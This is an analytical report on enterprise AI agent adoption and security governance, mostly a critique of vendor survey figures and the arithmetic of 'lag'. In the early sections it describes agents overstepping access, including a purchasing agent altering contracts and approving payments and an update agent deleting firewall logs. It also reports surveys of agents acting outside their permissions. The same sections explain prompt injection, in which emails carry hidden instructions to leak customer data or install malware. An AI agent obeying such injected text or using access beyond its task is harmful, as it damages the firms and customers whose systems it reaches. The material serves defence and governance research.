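# Measuring the lag between enterprise AI agent adoption and security governance

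## Agents, security governance and the meaning of a lag

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools or accounts, rather than only producing text. Companies use agents for work such as sorting support tickets, approving purchases and installing software updates. An agent needs some of the access that an employee in the same job would have, so it concerns a company's security staff as well as the department that wants it. Security governance is the inventory, approval, access limits, monitoring and incident planning that an organisation applies to its agents.

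Many security specialists believe that organisations adopt agents faster than they govern them. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that companies took months to move from AI that answers questions to AI that acts, whereas earlier technologies gave them years or decades to work out rules. Testing whether governance lags adoption requires comparing, over time, how many organisations have adopted agents with how many have a given control. Published figures for both conflict, and a gap between adoption and control does not necessarily cause security incidents. Neither problem can be addressed until the terms are clearly defined. Even "adoption" can mean a pilot, a live system or any use of agents at all.

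### What an enterprise agent does

A customer of an imaginary online furniture shop emails to say that they have moved and would like their order sent to the new address. An ordinary chatbot could draft a reply, and a clerk would then change the address in the customer database by hand.

An agent does the whole job, and no employee has to read the email. The software passes the email to a language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The model returns an instruction to look up the customer. The software runs the search and feeds the result back to the model, which returns a second instruction, to change the address, and then a third, to send a confirmation.

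National cyber agencies define such systems in similar terms. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, describes systems that rely on an AI model to interpret a situation, make decisions and take actions, and that operate without continuous human intervention. The last condition is hard to apply to some software. If the furniture shop's software waits for a clerk to click "approve" before it changes an address, it still acts through an account, but some people would call it an assistant rather than an agent. A survey that includes such software can report a higher adoption rate than one that excludes it.

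The agent's access rights matter because a mistake or an attack can affect anything the agent's login can reach. The furniture shop might create a login that can only change the delivery address on an open order. Or it might save an afternoon's work by giving the agent a clerk's full account, which can issue refunds and export the customer list. The agencies give realistic examples of such broad access, including an email assistant that can write to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings.

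The other weakness is that the agent reads text from strangers. Anyone who knows the shop's address can email it, and the model receives both that email and the shop's instructions as text, with no dependable barrier between them. An attacker can therefore write an email containing an instruction, such as a request to send other customers' details to an outside address, and the model may follow it as if it came from the shop. Security staff call this prompt injection. In the agencies' example, criminals hide instructions in phishing emails to make an email-monitoring agent download malicious software.

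The danger is greatest when an agent has wide access and also reads untrusted text. If an agent reads hostile emails but can only sort them into folders, the worst it can do is misfile them.

In one of the agencies' scenarios of such a failure, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with few rights manipulates a trusted program that has many. Staff notice late because the logs show a trusted agent approving payments, which looks normal.

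### The parts of security governance

The six agencies, all from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published their guidance on 1 May 2026. Two are American (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency), and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the document is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. It contains about 30 pages of advice for the developers, vendors and operators of agents. The agencies want companies to fit agents into their existing security practice and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

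Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, also wrote a short summary, which the business site New Business reprinted. The summary states more plainly than the full guidance who must be responsible for what. Together, the two texts cover six parts of governance.

- An inventory lists every agent that the company runs. The agencies recommend a registry that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. They also advise companies to deny access to any agent that the registry lacks.
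- A named owner answers for each agent. The agencies ask companies to set out risk ownership and legal accountability in their policies. The NCSC wants a company to know who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.
- Approval before launch depends on a security review, a check by security or IT staff before the agent goes live. The joint guidance has no single sign-off step. The agencies recommend the ingredients of one: threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack or misuse the agent), tests in an isolated environment, and a phased launch in which the agent gains access and independence by degrees. The NCSC comes closer to a rule, since it wants the company to settle who approves access before anyone connects the agent to real systems or data.
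- Limited credentials restrict the passwords, keys and tokens with which an agent logs in. Each agent should have its own identity, the least access that its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task ends. Attackers find it easier to steal keys that never change or that several agents share.
- Monitoring means recording what an agent reads, which tools it uses and what it does, and flagging anything unusual. The agencies advise keeping logs where agents cannot alter them. They describe an update agent that deletes a company's firewall logs because an insider slipped the request into an ordinary instruction and the agent's permissions allowed it.
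- An incident plan sets out how staff will detect, contain and recover from an attack on an agent. The agencies want companies to test the plan as well as write it, and the NCSC wants it to cover failures, misuse and loss of control.

A company can have any of these controls without the others, so no one can check a figure for "the share of companies that govern their agents" until its author says which control it counts. The controls also depend on each other. Monitoring covers only the agents that staff know about, so a company with no inventory may sincerely report that it monitors all its agents even if it misses some.

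The existence of a control also doesn't show that it works. The company in the purchasing scenario checked its agent's permissions at launch, so its security chief could truthfully answer "yes" to a survey question about approval. The problem arose because the company never checked them again.

Official advice is still changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the NCSC published interim advice in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity. Formal guidance will replace it. Anyone tracking a control over several years has to keep its definition fixed, or a stricter definition will look like a decline in governance.

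### Level gap and time lag

The idea that rules trail technology is much older than AI. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay before laws and customs adapt to new material conditions, such as factories and tools. He tried to measure this lag for industrial accidents in the United States. By his estimate, accidents became common enough to warrant compensation laws between about 1850 and 1870, and states passed those laws around 1915, about half a century later.

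Ogburn could date the laws fairly precisely, because most states passed them within a few years. The starting date was harder to set because industry had grown gradually, and Ogburn had to infer it from figures on coal, iron, railways and city populations. Agent adoption is gradual too, so measuring a lag requires an agreed starting point.

Let A(t) be the share of firms that have adopted agents at date t, and G(t) the share that have a particular control, such as an inventory. Two different quantities compare them:

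level gap at date t = A(t) − G(t)

time lag at share x = (date when G reaches x) − (date when A reaches x)

Suppose adoption reaches 30% of firms in month 12 and 60% in month 26, and the control reaches 30% in month 26. The time lag at 30% is 26 − 12 = 14 months, and the level gap in month 26 is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points. On a graph with time on the horizontal axis, the time lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the level gap is the vertical distance. Statisticians have used the horizontal measure for other subjects. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) calls it "time distance" and presents it as a complement to the usual methods.

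The time lag and the level gap can move separately. Suppose that the control always follows adoption by exactly 14 months. The share with the control today then equals the share that had adopted 14 months ago, or G(t) = A(t − 14), and the level gap is A(t) − A(t − 14), the growth in adoption over the past 14 months. If adoption then slows and reaches only 70% in month 40, the control stands at 60% in that month and the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10. The gap shrinks because adoption has slowed, even though security teams are no faster than before. During a boom, the gap widens even though every firm takes as long as before to add the control.

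A single survey of current practice gives the level gap and never the time lag. If researchers survey firms in month 26 and find 60% with agents and 30% with the control, they know the gap is 30 points. At least three histories fit that result:

| | Adoption reached 30% | Control reached 30% | Time lag at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady adoption | month 12 | month 26 | 14 months |
| Sudden rush | month 23 | month 26 | 3 months |
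| Control came early, then stalled | month 12 | month 8 | −4 months |

In the last row the control came first, perhaps because cautious firms wrote their rules before they bought any agents. The month-26 answers alone do not distinguish this row from the other two. To measure a time lag, researchers need either dated records or repeated surveys that use the same question, the same definition of an agent and the same kind of firms. They could also ask each firm when it launched its first agent and when it introduced the control, but those dates would depend on people's memories.

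Even repeated surveys can give only a minimum length for some lags. Adoption reaches 60% in month 26, when the control has not yet reached that level. If the control is still below 60% in month 32, the data show only that the lag at 60% exceeds six months.

If 60% of firms run agents and 30% have a given security control, the level gap is 30 points, but the share of firms running agents without the control could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is 30% if every firm with the control also runs agents, and 60% if none of them do. Only a cross-tabulation, which counts the firms that have both, can narrow this range.

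### Firms, agents or employees

The result also depends on the base, the group that a percentage describes. Subtracting shares with different bases gives a meaningless result. If 60% of all firms have agents and half of those adopters have the control, then 30% of all firms have agents without the control, a gap of 30 points. Subtracting 50 from 60 gives 10 points, which understates the gap.

A careful analyst still has to choose between counting firms, agents and employees. Consider four invented firms, where the control is a security review before launch:

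| Firm | Staff | Staff who use agents | Staff who use only reviewed agents | Agents | Reviewed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 200 | 40 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 15 | 15 |
| Small | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No agents | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four firms (75%) have adopted agents and two (50%) carry out reviews, a level gap of 25 points. Of the 12,500 employees, 2,500 (20%) use agents and 2,000 (16%) use only reviewed ones, a gap of 4 points. Only 55 of the 220 agents have passed a review, so 75% are running without one. A vendor selling review software and a company defending its record could each accurately quote a figure that suits it. The figures differ because the large firm reviewed its few popular agents but not its 160 little-used ones, and because it counts as one firm however many agents it has.

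The right base depends on the purpose. A regulator deciding which firms to write to needs figures based on firms, while someone estimating how many openings attackers have needs figures based on agents. Even then, 160 unreviewed agents with narrow access may matter less than one with a finance director's login.

Agents are also the hardest of the three to count. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite more than 80 machine identities for every human one in company systems, but that figure includes automated workflows and ordinary service accounts, which programs use to log in to one another, as well as AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some agents also create temporary sub-agents to handle parts of a task. If an agent starts ten sub-agents that each run for a minute, an analyst could count one agent or eleven, which changes the share of agents that have been reviewed.

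## One vendor survey in detail: Gravitee, December 2025

Many of the most quoted figures on agents and security come from one report, *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, which Gravitee published in February 2026. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, and now for managing AI agents too. In its announcement, Gravitee (2026) said that firms were deploying agents too fast for their security teams to keep up.

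Gravitee benefits if readers believe this. In April, Gravitee (2026) used the results to launch AI Gateway, a product that controls and records the traffic between agents, language models and tools. In CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), Gravitee's chief executive, Rory Blundell, said the study started from the hypothesis that businesses had not yet caught up with agent governance, and that the research had validated it. A company with a stake in the answer can still run a fair poll, but readers have more reason to check who answered and what the pollsters asked.

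### Who answered

Gravitee published more about its method than many vendors do. According to the method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom. They worked in banks and other firms with at least 250 employees, as chief information or technology officers, vice-presidents of engineering or DevOps (building and running software), or heads of platform or API management.

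The list contains no security jobs. A vice-president of engineering may know roughly how many agents the firm's developers have built, but would often hear about a security incident second-hand. They could miss incidents that the security team kept to itself, or count a software fault that the team would have dismissed. Heads of API management are also the people Gravitee sells to.

Some sources give a second sample size of 919, which the site Claw Times describes as executives and practitioners. Neither Gravitee's announcements nor the retellings explain how the 919 relate to the 750, or whether the groups overlap. The 750 were all senior managers, so results for "technical teams" probably come from the 919.

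| Result | Describes | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 80.9% are past planning and are testing agents or running them in production | Technical teams | Probably the 919 |
| 14.4% have full security and IT approval | Teams, though some writers say agents | Probably the 919 |
| 82% are confident that their policies prevent unauthorised agent actions | Executives | The 919, according to Claw Times |
| 88% experienced or suspected an incident | Firms | The 750 |
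| 36.9 agents per firm, or about 3 million in total | Large US and UK firms | The 750 |

Claw Times attributes the 88% to the 919 as well, but Gravitee and CSO Online both attribute it to the Opinion Matters poll.

The survey's separate results for executives and technical staff are a strength, because executives can report what the policy is and engineers can report whether anyone follows it. Some writers ignore this distinction. *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* (nocode.tech, 2026) contrasts the 82% of executives who were confident with incidents at 88% of "those same organisations". If one group had given both answers, at least 70% of it (88 + 82 − 100) would have reported both confidence and an incident, but there is no such minimum if the answers came from two groups.

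The two answers are also compatible. A firm could sincerely report both an incident and confidence in its policy if the policy had stopped an agent from doing something it shouldn't have.

### "Experienced or suspected"

CSO Online published the question behind the 88% figure. Opinion Matters asked respondents whether their organisation had "experienced or suspected" an "AI agent-related" security or privacy incident in the previous year.

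That wording covers both false alarms and serious breaches. A manager could answer yes if they had suspected an agent of reading a confidential file and found that it hadn't, or if an attacker had taken over an agent and stolen the firm's customer records. "AI agent-related" also doesn't require the agent to have caused the incident. Each firm counts once, whether it had a single false alarm or fifty breaches.

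Gravitee's examples extend the category further. In its February announcement, Gravitee mentioned cases of agents exposing confidential data or deleting databases without permission, which are clearly security incidents. It also mentioned agents acting on outdated or incomplete information, which most security teams would treat as a work error rather than a security incident.

Some reported events were serious. nocode.tech quotes a respondent whose team found, during a launch, that a supposedly read-only agent was making API calls with elevated permissions. The 88% combines confirmed incidents with unconfirmed suspicions, and Gravitee does not give separate shares for the two in its announcements.

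The adoption figure also suggests that respondents read the incident question loosely. Although 88% reported having had or suspected an agent incident, only 80.9% of technical teams had got past planning. If both figures described the same firms, at least 7% of those firms would have had or suspected an incident before testing any agents of their own. That is possible, since employees may use agents without permission and suppliers may run them, but a loosely worded question or a difference between the two samples would explain it equally well.

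Writers who repeated the figure often dropped "suspected", and so did Gravitee. In March, it said that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident. It also described incidents "caused by autonomous systems" in financial services and transport, and said that over 80% of organisations in all major industries admitted to AI-related data leaks. The survey question covered agent-related incidents, whether or not data had leaked.

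Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, went further and called the incidents "reportable", which usually means a firm has a legal duty to notify a regulator. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a research paper on controlling what agents may do, kept the words "confirmed or suspected". It attributes the 88% to an unnamed enterprise survey, citing a Help Net Security article, so a reader could take it for independent confirmation of Gravitee's result, though it is probably the same number.

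nocode.tech's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* credits Gravitee's report with finding that 18% of firms confirmed an incident and another 36% caught a near miss, an event stopped before it did damage. The same site elsewhere gives Gravitee's figure as 88%. The combined 54% probably comes from a smaller survey by another organisation.

Gravitee has since published a much lower figure. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers a new edition of the report, for which Gravitee surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US. Of these, 52% had "experienced" an incident in the previous 12 months. If Gravitee left "suspected" out of the new question, that change could account for much of the 36-point difference. The new respondents could also differ from the old ones. The incident rate could have fallen too, but a fall that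 large would be surprising in a year when firms were running many more agents.

### Full approval of teams or of agents

The 14.4% figure matters most to the question of lag because it is the survey's closest measure of security review. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives it as the share with full security and IT approval for agents going live. Dumbris, who was promoting software that checks agents' connections to outside tools, gave two incompatible versions on one page, first that 14.4% of agents had passed complete approval and then that 14.4% of organisations had complete approval for every agent they ran.

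The version about organisations is much more plausible. Respondents answered for their own team or firm, so the proportion who said all their agents go live with approval is a share of teams or firms. To calculate a share of agents, Gravitee would have had to ask each respondent how many agents they had and how many had been approved.

Suppose 100 teams run 20 agents each, and 14 of the teams approve all of their agents. If each of the other 86 teams left one agent unapproved, 1,914 of the 2,000 agents, or about 96%, would be approved. If those 86 teams approved none, the share would be 14%. The survey result fits both cases, so it cannot support Dumbris's statement that eight and a half out of ten agents run without complete approval.

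"Full" approval is also a demanding standard. A firm might give a short check to an agent that sorts support tickets and reserve a complete review for agents that can spend money. Its engineers could then truthfully say that not every agent gets full approval. Manish Jain of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told CSO Online that firms will have too many agents to approve each one without halting innovation, and recommended continuous oversight after setting some initial limits. Some firms that fall short on approval may therefore have chosen a different control.

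Subtracting 14.4 from 80.9 gives a level gap of 66.5 percentage points, provided both shares describe the same teams. This overstates the gap because the 80.9% includes teams that are still testing, and agents in testing don't yet need final approval. If half of the teams in the 80.9% were only testing and every team with full approval had gone live, about 26% of all teams would be running live agents without full approval.

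The true share probably lies between 26% and 66.5%, so a large minority of the surveyed teams, and possibly a majority, admit to incomplete review. This is one of the more credible results in the report because respondents had little reason to invent a failing in their own firm.

### How 750 answers became 3 million agents

Gravitee did not count 3 million agents. According to CSO Online, it took the average number of agents that respondents reported and multiplied it by government estimates of the number of firms with 250 or more employees:

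36.9 agents per firm × (8,250 UK firms + 77,000 US firms) = 36.9 × 85,250 ≈ 3.15 million agents

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on the average of 36.9 agents per firm. The number of agents per firm probably varies widely, and a few very large values can greatly change an average. If 740 of the 750 firms ran 20 agents each and the other ten ran 1,290 each, the average would be 36.9, and those ten firms would account for almost half of the agents. A poll that missed them would produce an average of 20 and a national total of 1.7 million.

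The calculation also assumes that the respondents' firms are typical of all large firms, but people whose companies already use agents may be more willing to answer a long survey about them. If only half of all large firms had agents, and those firms averaged 36.9 agents each, the total would be about 1.6 million. The mix of countries adds a smaller uncertainty, since American firms make up two-thirds of the sample but 90% of the firms in the calculation.

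Respondents may not have known the answer. Jain also told CSO Online that many organisations do not know how many agents they have or where those agents run. A technology chief at a firm without an inventory had to guess at a number.

In its releases, Gravitee compared the 3 million agents with Walmart's global workforce. Some agents run for only a minute, so the comparison conveys how many agents there are but not how much work they do or how much access they have.

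By June the estimate had more than doubled. CIO Influence's *New data shows 7+ million AI agents already at large* reported Gravitee's new figure of 7.2 million, from another Opinion Matters poll of 750 technology executives, alongside the launch of a new platform to manage them. If the number of firms is the same, that is about 84 agents per firm. The number of agents may well have grown that fast in 2026, but two polls of 750 people can also produce quite different averages if one includes a few more firms with very large numbers of agents.

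### Monitored or unmonitored

The February and April announcements put the share of agents without active monitoring or security at 47%. Intelligibberish reported the reverse, that only 47.1% of agents receive monitoring or security. Dumbris gave 52.9% as unmonitored or only partly monitored, and CSO Online gave an average of 53% unmonitored. Since 47.1 and 52.9 add up to 100, someone evidently swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

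The arithmetic supports Gravitee's version. The company described 1.5 million of 3.15 million agents as at risk, which matches 47% (1.48 million) better than 53% (1.67 million). nocode.tech put average monitoring coverage at 52% and reported that it barely changed between the December poll and a follow-up in April. According to DIGIT, firms were monitoring 56% of agents by April. Both coverage figures are closer to 53% than to 47%.

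However, CSO Online took its 53% from the findings, and the decimals in the other accounts look like figures copied from the report. Gravitee could have made the error while writing its announcement and then repeated it. The evidence is inconclusive, so "about half" is the most precise figure anyone should quote.

The 6-point difference affects estimates of how much monitoring has improved. DIGIT reported that firms monitored 57% of their agents by November 2026, which is a gain of ten points in under a year if the December 2025 figure was 47%, but only four if it was 53%.

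Either figure is an average of firms' percentages, which can differ widely from the share of all agents. In the earlier invented example, the three adopters had reviewed 40% of their agents on average, but only 25% of all the agents had passed a review. Gravitee's estimate of 1.5 million agents at risk assumes that firms with large fleets monitor the same proportion of their agents as firms with small ones.

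David Shipley, head of the security training company Beauceron Security, told CSO Online that the real unmonitored share must be higher than 53%. That is plausible, since respondents could only estimate the share among the agents they knew about.

### The polls that followed

Gravitee's repeated polls could be more useful than the original report, because a series with fixed questions could show whether governance is catching up.

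According to DIGIT, the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% in April 2026 to 16% in November, while the monitored share of agents rose by one percentage point. A firm that grew from 100 agents with 56% monitored to 200 with 57% monitored would have gone from 44 unmonitored agents to 86. Many firms therefore probably have more unmonitored agents than they did in the spring.

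Respondents' self-assessments changed much more than their monitoring did, which makes them a poor measure of governance. Confidence in visibility rose by nine points between December and April, according to nocode.tech. Between April and November, the share of leaders who described their organisations as very prepared for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%. Leaders may have become more realistic after a year of publicity about agent failures, with no change in their defences.

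The November answers also seem inconsistent, since 52% of respondents reported an incident in the past year but 58% said they had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident. The 58% may cover a longer period, or some respondents may not have counted an attack that began elsewhere as an agent incident.

Even with consistent wording, these polls would not measure a time lag, because the monitored share is a percentage of agents, while the share with more than 150 agents is a percentage of organisations. To measure the lag, Gravitee would have to ask firms in each wave whether they run agents and whether they monitor all of them.

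## Why other industry surveys give different answers

At least eight surveys asked firms about trouble with AI agents between August 2025 and autumn 2026, with results ranging from 19.5% to Gravitee's 88%. Results for governance vary just as widely. The surveys also differ in their questions, their respondents and what they mean by "agent".

### Eight surveys of trouble with agents

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they asked about, but their surveys did not always produce high figures. For example, the 19.5% figure comes from *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) by NeuralTrust, which sells security software for agents.

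The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, reported agent incidents at 65% of firms in a survey for Token Security, which manages the logins of agents and other software. Days earlier, its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) had reported 47%, from a survey for Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents. Each sponsor paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire.

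Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, polled 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which protects APIs and agents. According to TechInformed, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, which sells login and identity software, gives 58% for "issues or close calls" with AI of any kind. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that three in four of 1,100 respondents had encountered an AI-related security issue or warning sign. The article names no sponsor, but its only outside commentator works for Illumio, a network security company.

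The remaining survey, with 18% confirmed incidents and 36% near misses, belongs to VentureBeat, a technology news site, although nocode.tech credited it to Gravitee. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* gives the same figures, which total 54%, from 107 firms that answered in June 2026. *54% of Enterprises Have Had an AI Agent Incident* (Anaya, 2026) also credits VentureBeat. nocode.tech seems to have attached Gravitee's name and sample size to VentureBeat's results. It also gave 47% as the share of firms whose agents had exceeded their permissions, but in the Zenity survey that share was 53%, and 47% was the share with an incident.

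| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | Fieldwork | Event | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | Security for agents | 164 security and data leaders | Aug–Sep 2025 | Security incident related to agents, no time limit | 19.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Security for agents | 445 IT and security professionals | Sep and Nov 2025 | Security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
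| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Identity management for software | 418 IT and security professionals | Jan 2026 | Agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
| Okta | Login and identity software | 292 executives | Mar 2026 | AI-related security issue or close call, past year | 58% |
| VentureBeat | Technology news | 107 people at firms with over 100 staff | Jun 2026 | Confirmed incident or near miss, past year | 54% (18% confirmed, 36% near miss) |
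| EMA for Cequence, from TechInformed | Security for APIs and agents | 202 leaders at firms with 1,000 or more staff | Not stated; published Aug 2026 | Agent acted outside its scope or access | 65% (29% with measurable impact, 36% near miss) |
| Probably for Illumio, from Zorz | Network security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Not stated; published Oct 2026 | AI-related security issue or warning sign, past year | About 75% |

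### Sampling error

Pollsters describe the effect of chance with a margin of error. If a researcher draws n people at random and a share p of them say yes, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95 in 100 random samples of the same size give a result within the margin of error of the true share. The margin is widest when the share is 50%, where it is 6.9 points for EMA's 202 respondents, 9.5 points for VentureBeat's 107, and 3.2 points for the 919 people in the larger of Gravitee's two samples.

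Sampling error is too small to explain the differences between these surveys. NeuralTrust's 19.5% and Gravitee's 88%, from 750 people, are 68.5 points apart, but their margins of error are 6.1 and 2.3 points respectively. The Cloud Security Alliance's own two surveys differ by 18 points, and the margin of error for a difference between samples of those sizes is 6.5 points.

The formula also accounts only for chance variation in who is selected. It assumes that the researcher picked people at random from all the firms of interest and that those people answered. VentureBeat states that its respondents selected themselves and that its figures are directional rather than precise. None of the other surveyors describes random selection either.

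A larger sample does not correct for self-selection. If half of all firms had had an incident, and those firms were twice as likely to answer a survey about incidents, about 67% of respondents would report one, whether the survey reached 100 firms or 100,000.

### The wording of the question

Much of the difference between these surveys comes from whether their headline results include near misses. VentureBeat and EMA each found near misses at 36% of firms and reported them separately. Without them, 18% of VentureBeat's firms had a confirmed incident, and 29% of EMA's had an out-of-scope action with measurable impact. NeuralTrust asked only about incidents and got 19.5%. The three headline results range from 19.5% to 65%, but the results for roughly the same kind of event range only from 18% to 29%.

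Surveys report higher rates when their questions cover more kinds of event. Gravitee asked about suspected incidents, Okta about close calls, and the survey in Zorz's article about warning signs. In that survey, about a quarter of respondents reported each of three events: an agent that connected to a system without approval, one that accessed data it should not have seen, and one that started an unapproved action. A firm needed only one such event to be counted among the three in four, so a longer list would have raised that share.

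Wording does not obviously explain Token Security's 65%. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that no respondent in Token's survey had experienced "zero material business impact", and that 61% reported data exposure. In EMA's survey, more than half of the firms with an out-of-scope action had caught it before it did material harm. Either the incidents at Token's respondents were much more harmful than those at EMA's, or Token's questionnaire made it hard for firms to report that their incidents were trivial.

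Sponsors also overstate survey results. In the Zenity survey, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said that this never happened. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, then described such violations as routine at nine in ten organisations. That figure is correct only if everyone who did not answer "never" had a violation, including people who may not have known.

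The press release for Token's survey announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) shows that the survey question was about firms that had discovered unapproved agents in the past year. An agent is no longer unknown once a firm has discovered it, and that firm may well have a better view of its systems than one that never looked.

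News reports also differed on whether the 29% of firms that EMA found had suffered measurable impact was a share of all firms. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* both gave it as a share of the 65% with an out-of-scope action, which would mean that only 19% of all firms suffered such an impact. TechInformed and Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) gave it as a share of all respondents. The arithmetic supports this second reading, since the 29.2% with an impact and the 35.6% with a near miss add up to 64.8%, which rounds to 65%. On the first reading, about a third of the firms with an out-of-scope action would have had neither an impact nor a near miss.

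### Eligible firms and the meaning of "agent"

EMA accepted only firms that were deploying or evaluating agents. NeuralTrust also accepted firms that had not begun, and these made up 46% of its respondents. Another 40% were running pilots, 10% had agents in production and 4% were extending them across departments.

The 19.5% who reported an incident were about 32 people. If they all worked at the 89 or so firms that had at least started a pilot, 36% of firms with agents had an incident. Using that base nearly doubles the lowest result in the table. NeuralTrust also did its fieldwork earlier than the others, when firms had had less time to experience an incident.

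NeuralTrust's summary obscures how few of its respondents had agents in production. It gives 72% as the share that "have implemented or are scaling" agents, but the share in the detailed answers is 14%, or 54% with pilots included. Whether the survey shows a governance gap depends on which figure is used. In the survey, 29% of firms reported comprehensive agent controls. The level gap is 43 points using the 72% figure but minus 15 points using the 14% figure, because more firms claimed the controls than had agents in production.

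Okta's survey counted a much broader range of tools as agents. It defined agents as systems that act without human intervention, but its examples included Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people use mainly to draft text or code for a person to check. With the question worded this way, 92% of executives reported moderate or widespread use. Okta's incident question was broader still because it covered all AI. A firm could have reported an "AI-related" security issue because an employee pasted a confidential contract into a chatbot, even if no agent was involved.

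Company size matters less than these definitions. VentureBeat found an incident or near miss at 49% of firms with 101 to 1,000 employees and at 63% of larger ones. About two-thirds of its respondents came from the smaller group. Reversing those proportions would raise the overall figure from 54% to about 58%, a small change compared with the gaps between surveys.

### Measures of governance

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their firms' AI programmes. Only 21% said that their firm had a mature governance model for agents. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of its 202 respondents are confident that their agents have no more access than they need, but only 33% of the same respondents set agents up with the least access that their task requires.

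Two large surveys followed in the autumn of 2026. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reported results from Splunk, Cisco's monitoring software business. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covered a poll by the research firm Vanson Bourne, apparently for the consultancy Avanade, whose chief executive comments on the results.

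The table below reverses the Splunk and Vanson Bourne results so that a higher share always means better governance. Splunk reported the 38% without clear ownership, and Vanson Bourne reported the 87% who wanted better controls.

| Survey | Respondents | Measure of governance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders involved in AI | Mature governance model for agents | 21% |
| EMA for Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders | Confident that agents lack excess access | 94% |
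| EMA for Cequence Security | The same 202 | Agents get only the access their task requires | 33% |
| Okta | 292 executives | Established strategy for AI deployment | 53% |
| Okta | The same 292 | Always apply the same security controls to agents as to staff | 34% |
| Splunk, from Palmer | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Clear ownership of AI monitoring | At most 62% |
| Vanson Bourne, from Pogorelec | 3,600 managers at firms with over $500 million in revenue | No need for better approval, monitoring and control | At most 13% |

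Deloitte's measure of mature governance is demanding. Its examples include clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and a full record of each agent's actions. A firm with two of these could reasonably answer that its governance was not yet mature, which would put it in the same 79% as a firm with none. NeuralTrust let respondents report partial controls, and 46% did, while 29% reported comprehensive controls and 25% reported none. Its survey therefore supports a figure of 29% for full control or 75% for at least some control.

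Vanson Bourne's question was easy to agree with, because few managers would say that approval and control of AI needs no improvement. It also mixed complaints about slow approval with complaints about weak control. Among the same respondents, 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and a manager tired of waiting for sign-off could agree that the approval process needs improvement even if the firm has strict controls.

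EMA's contrast between confidence and practice is more informative because the same people answered both questions. If 94% were confident and 67% gave agents broader access than the task required, at least 61% must have done both. However, SecureWorld splits the 94% into 48.5% who were "very confident" and 45.5% who were only "somewhat" confident. Counting only the very confident lowers that minimum from 61% to about 16%.

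The 33% comes from respondents' descriptions of how their firm gives access to new agents. Nobody inspected the agents, so the figure does not show that a third of firms had verified their agents' access. Some of the other two-thirds also had controls, since 38% of respondents gave agents broad access but reviewed it periodically.

SecureWorld also reports that 68% of respondents in the same survey said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped an agent deployment. EMA treats this as a sign that reviews come too late. But it also means that these respondents' firms had reviews with enough authority to hold up a launch, which fits poorly with the idea that governance is missing.

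Cequence also presented a share of respondents as a share of pilots when it announced that 31% of agent pilots had been paused, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to most of their firm's pilots that did not reach production, and 19% said they had been paused indefinitely and 12% said they had been dropped. The actual share of pilots paused or dropped could be much higher or lower than 31%.

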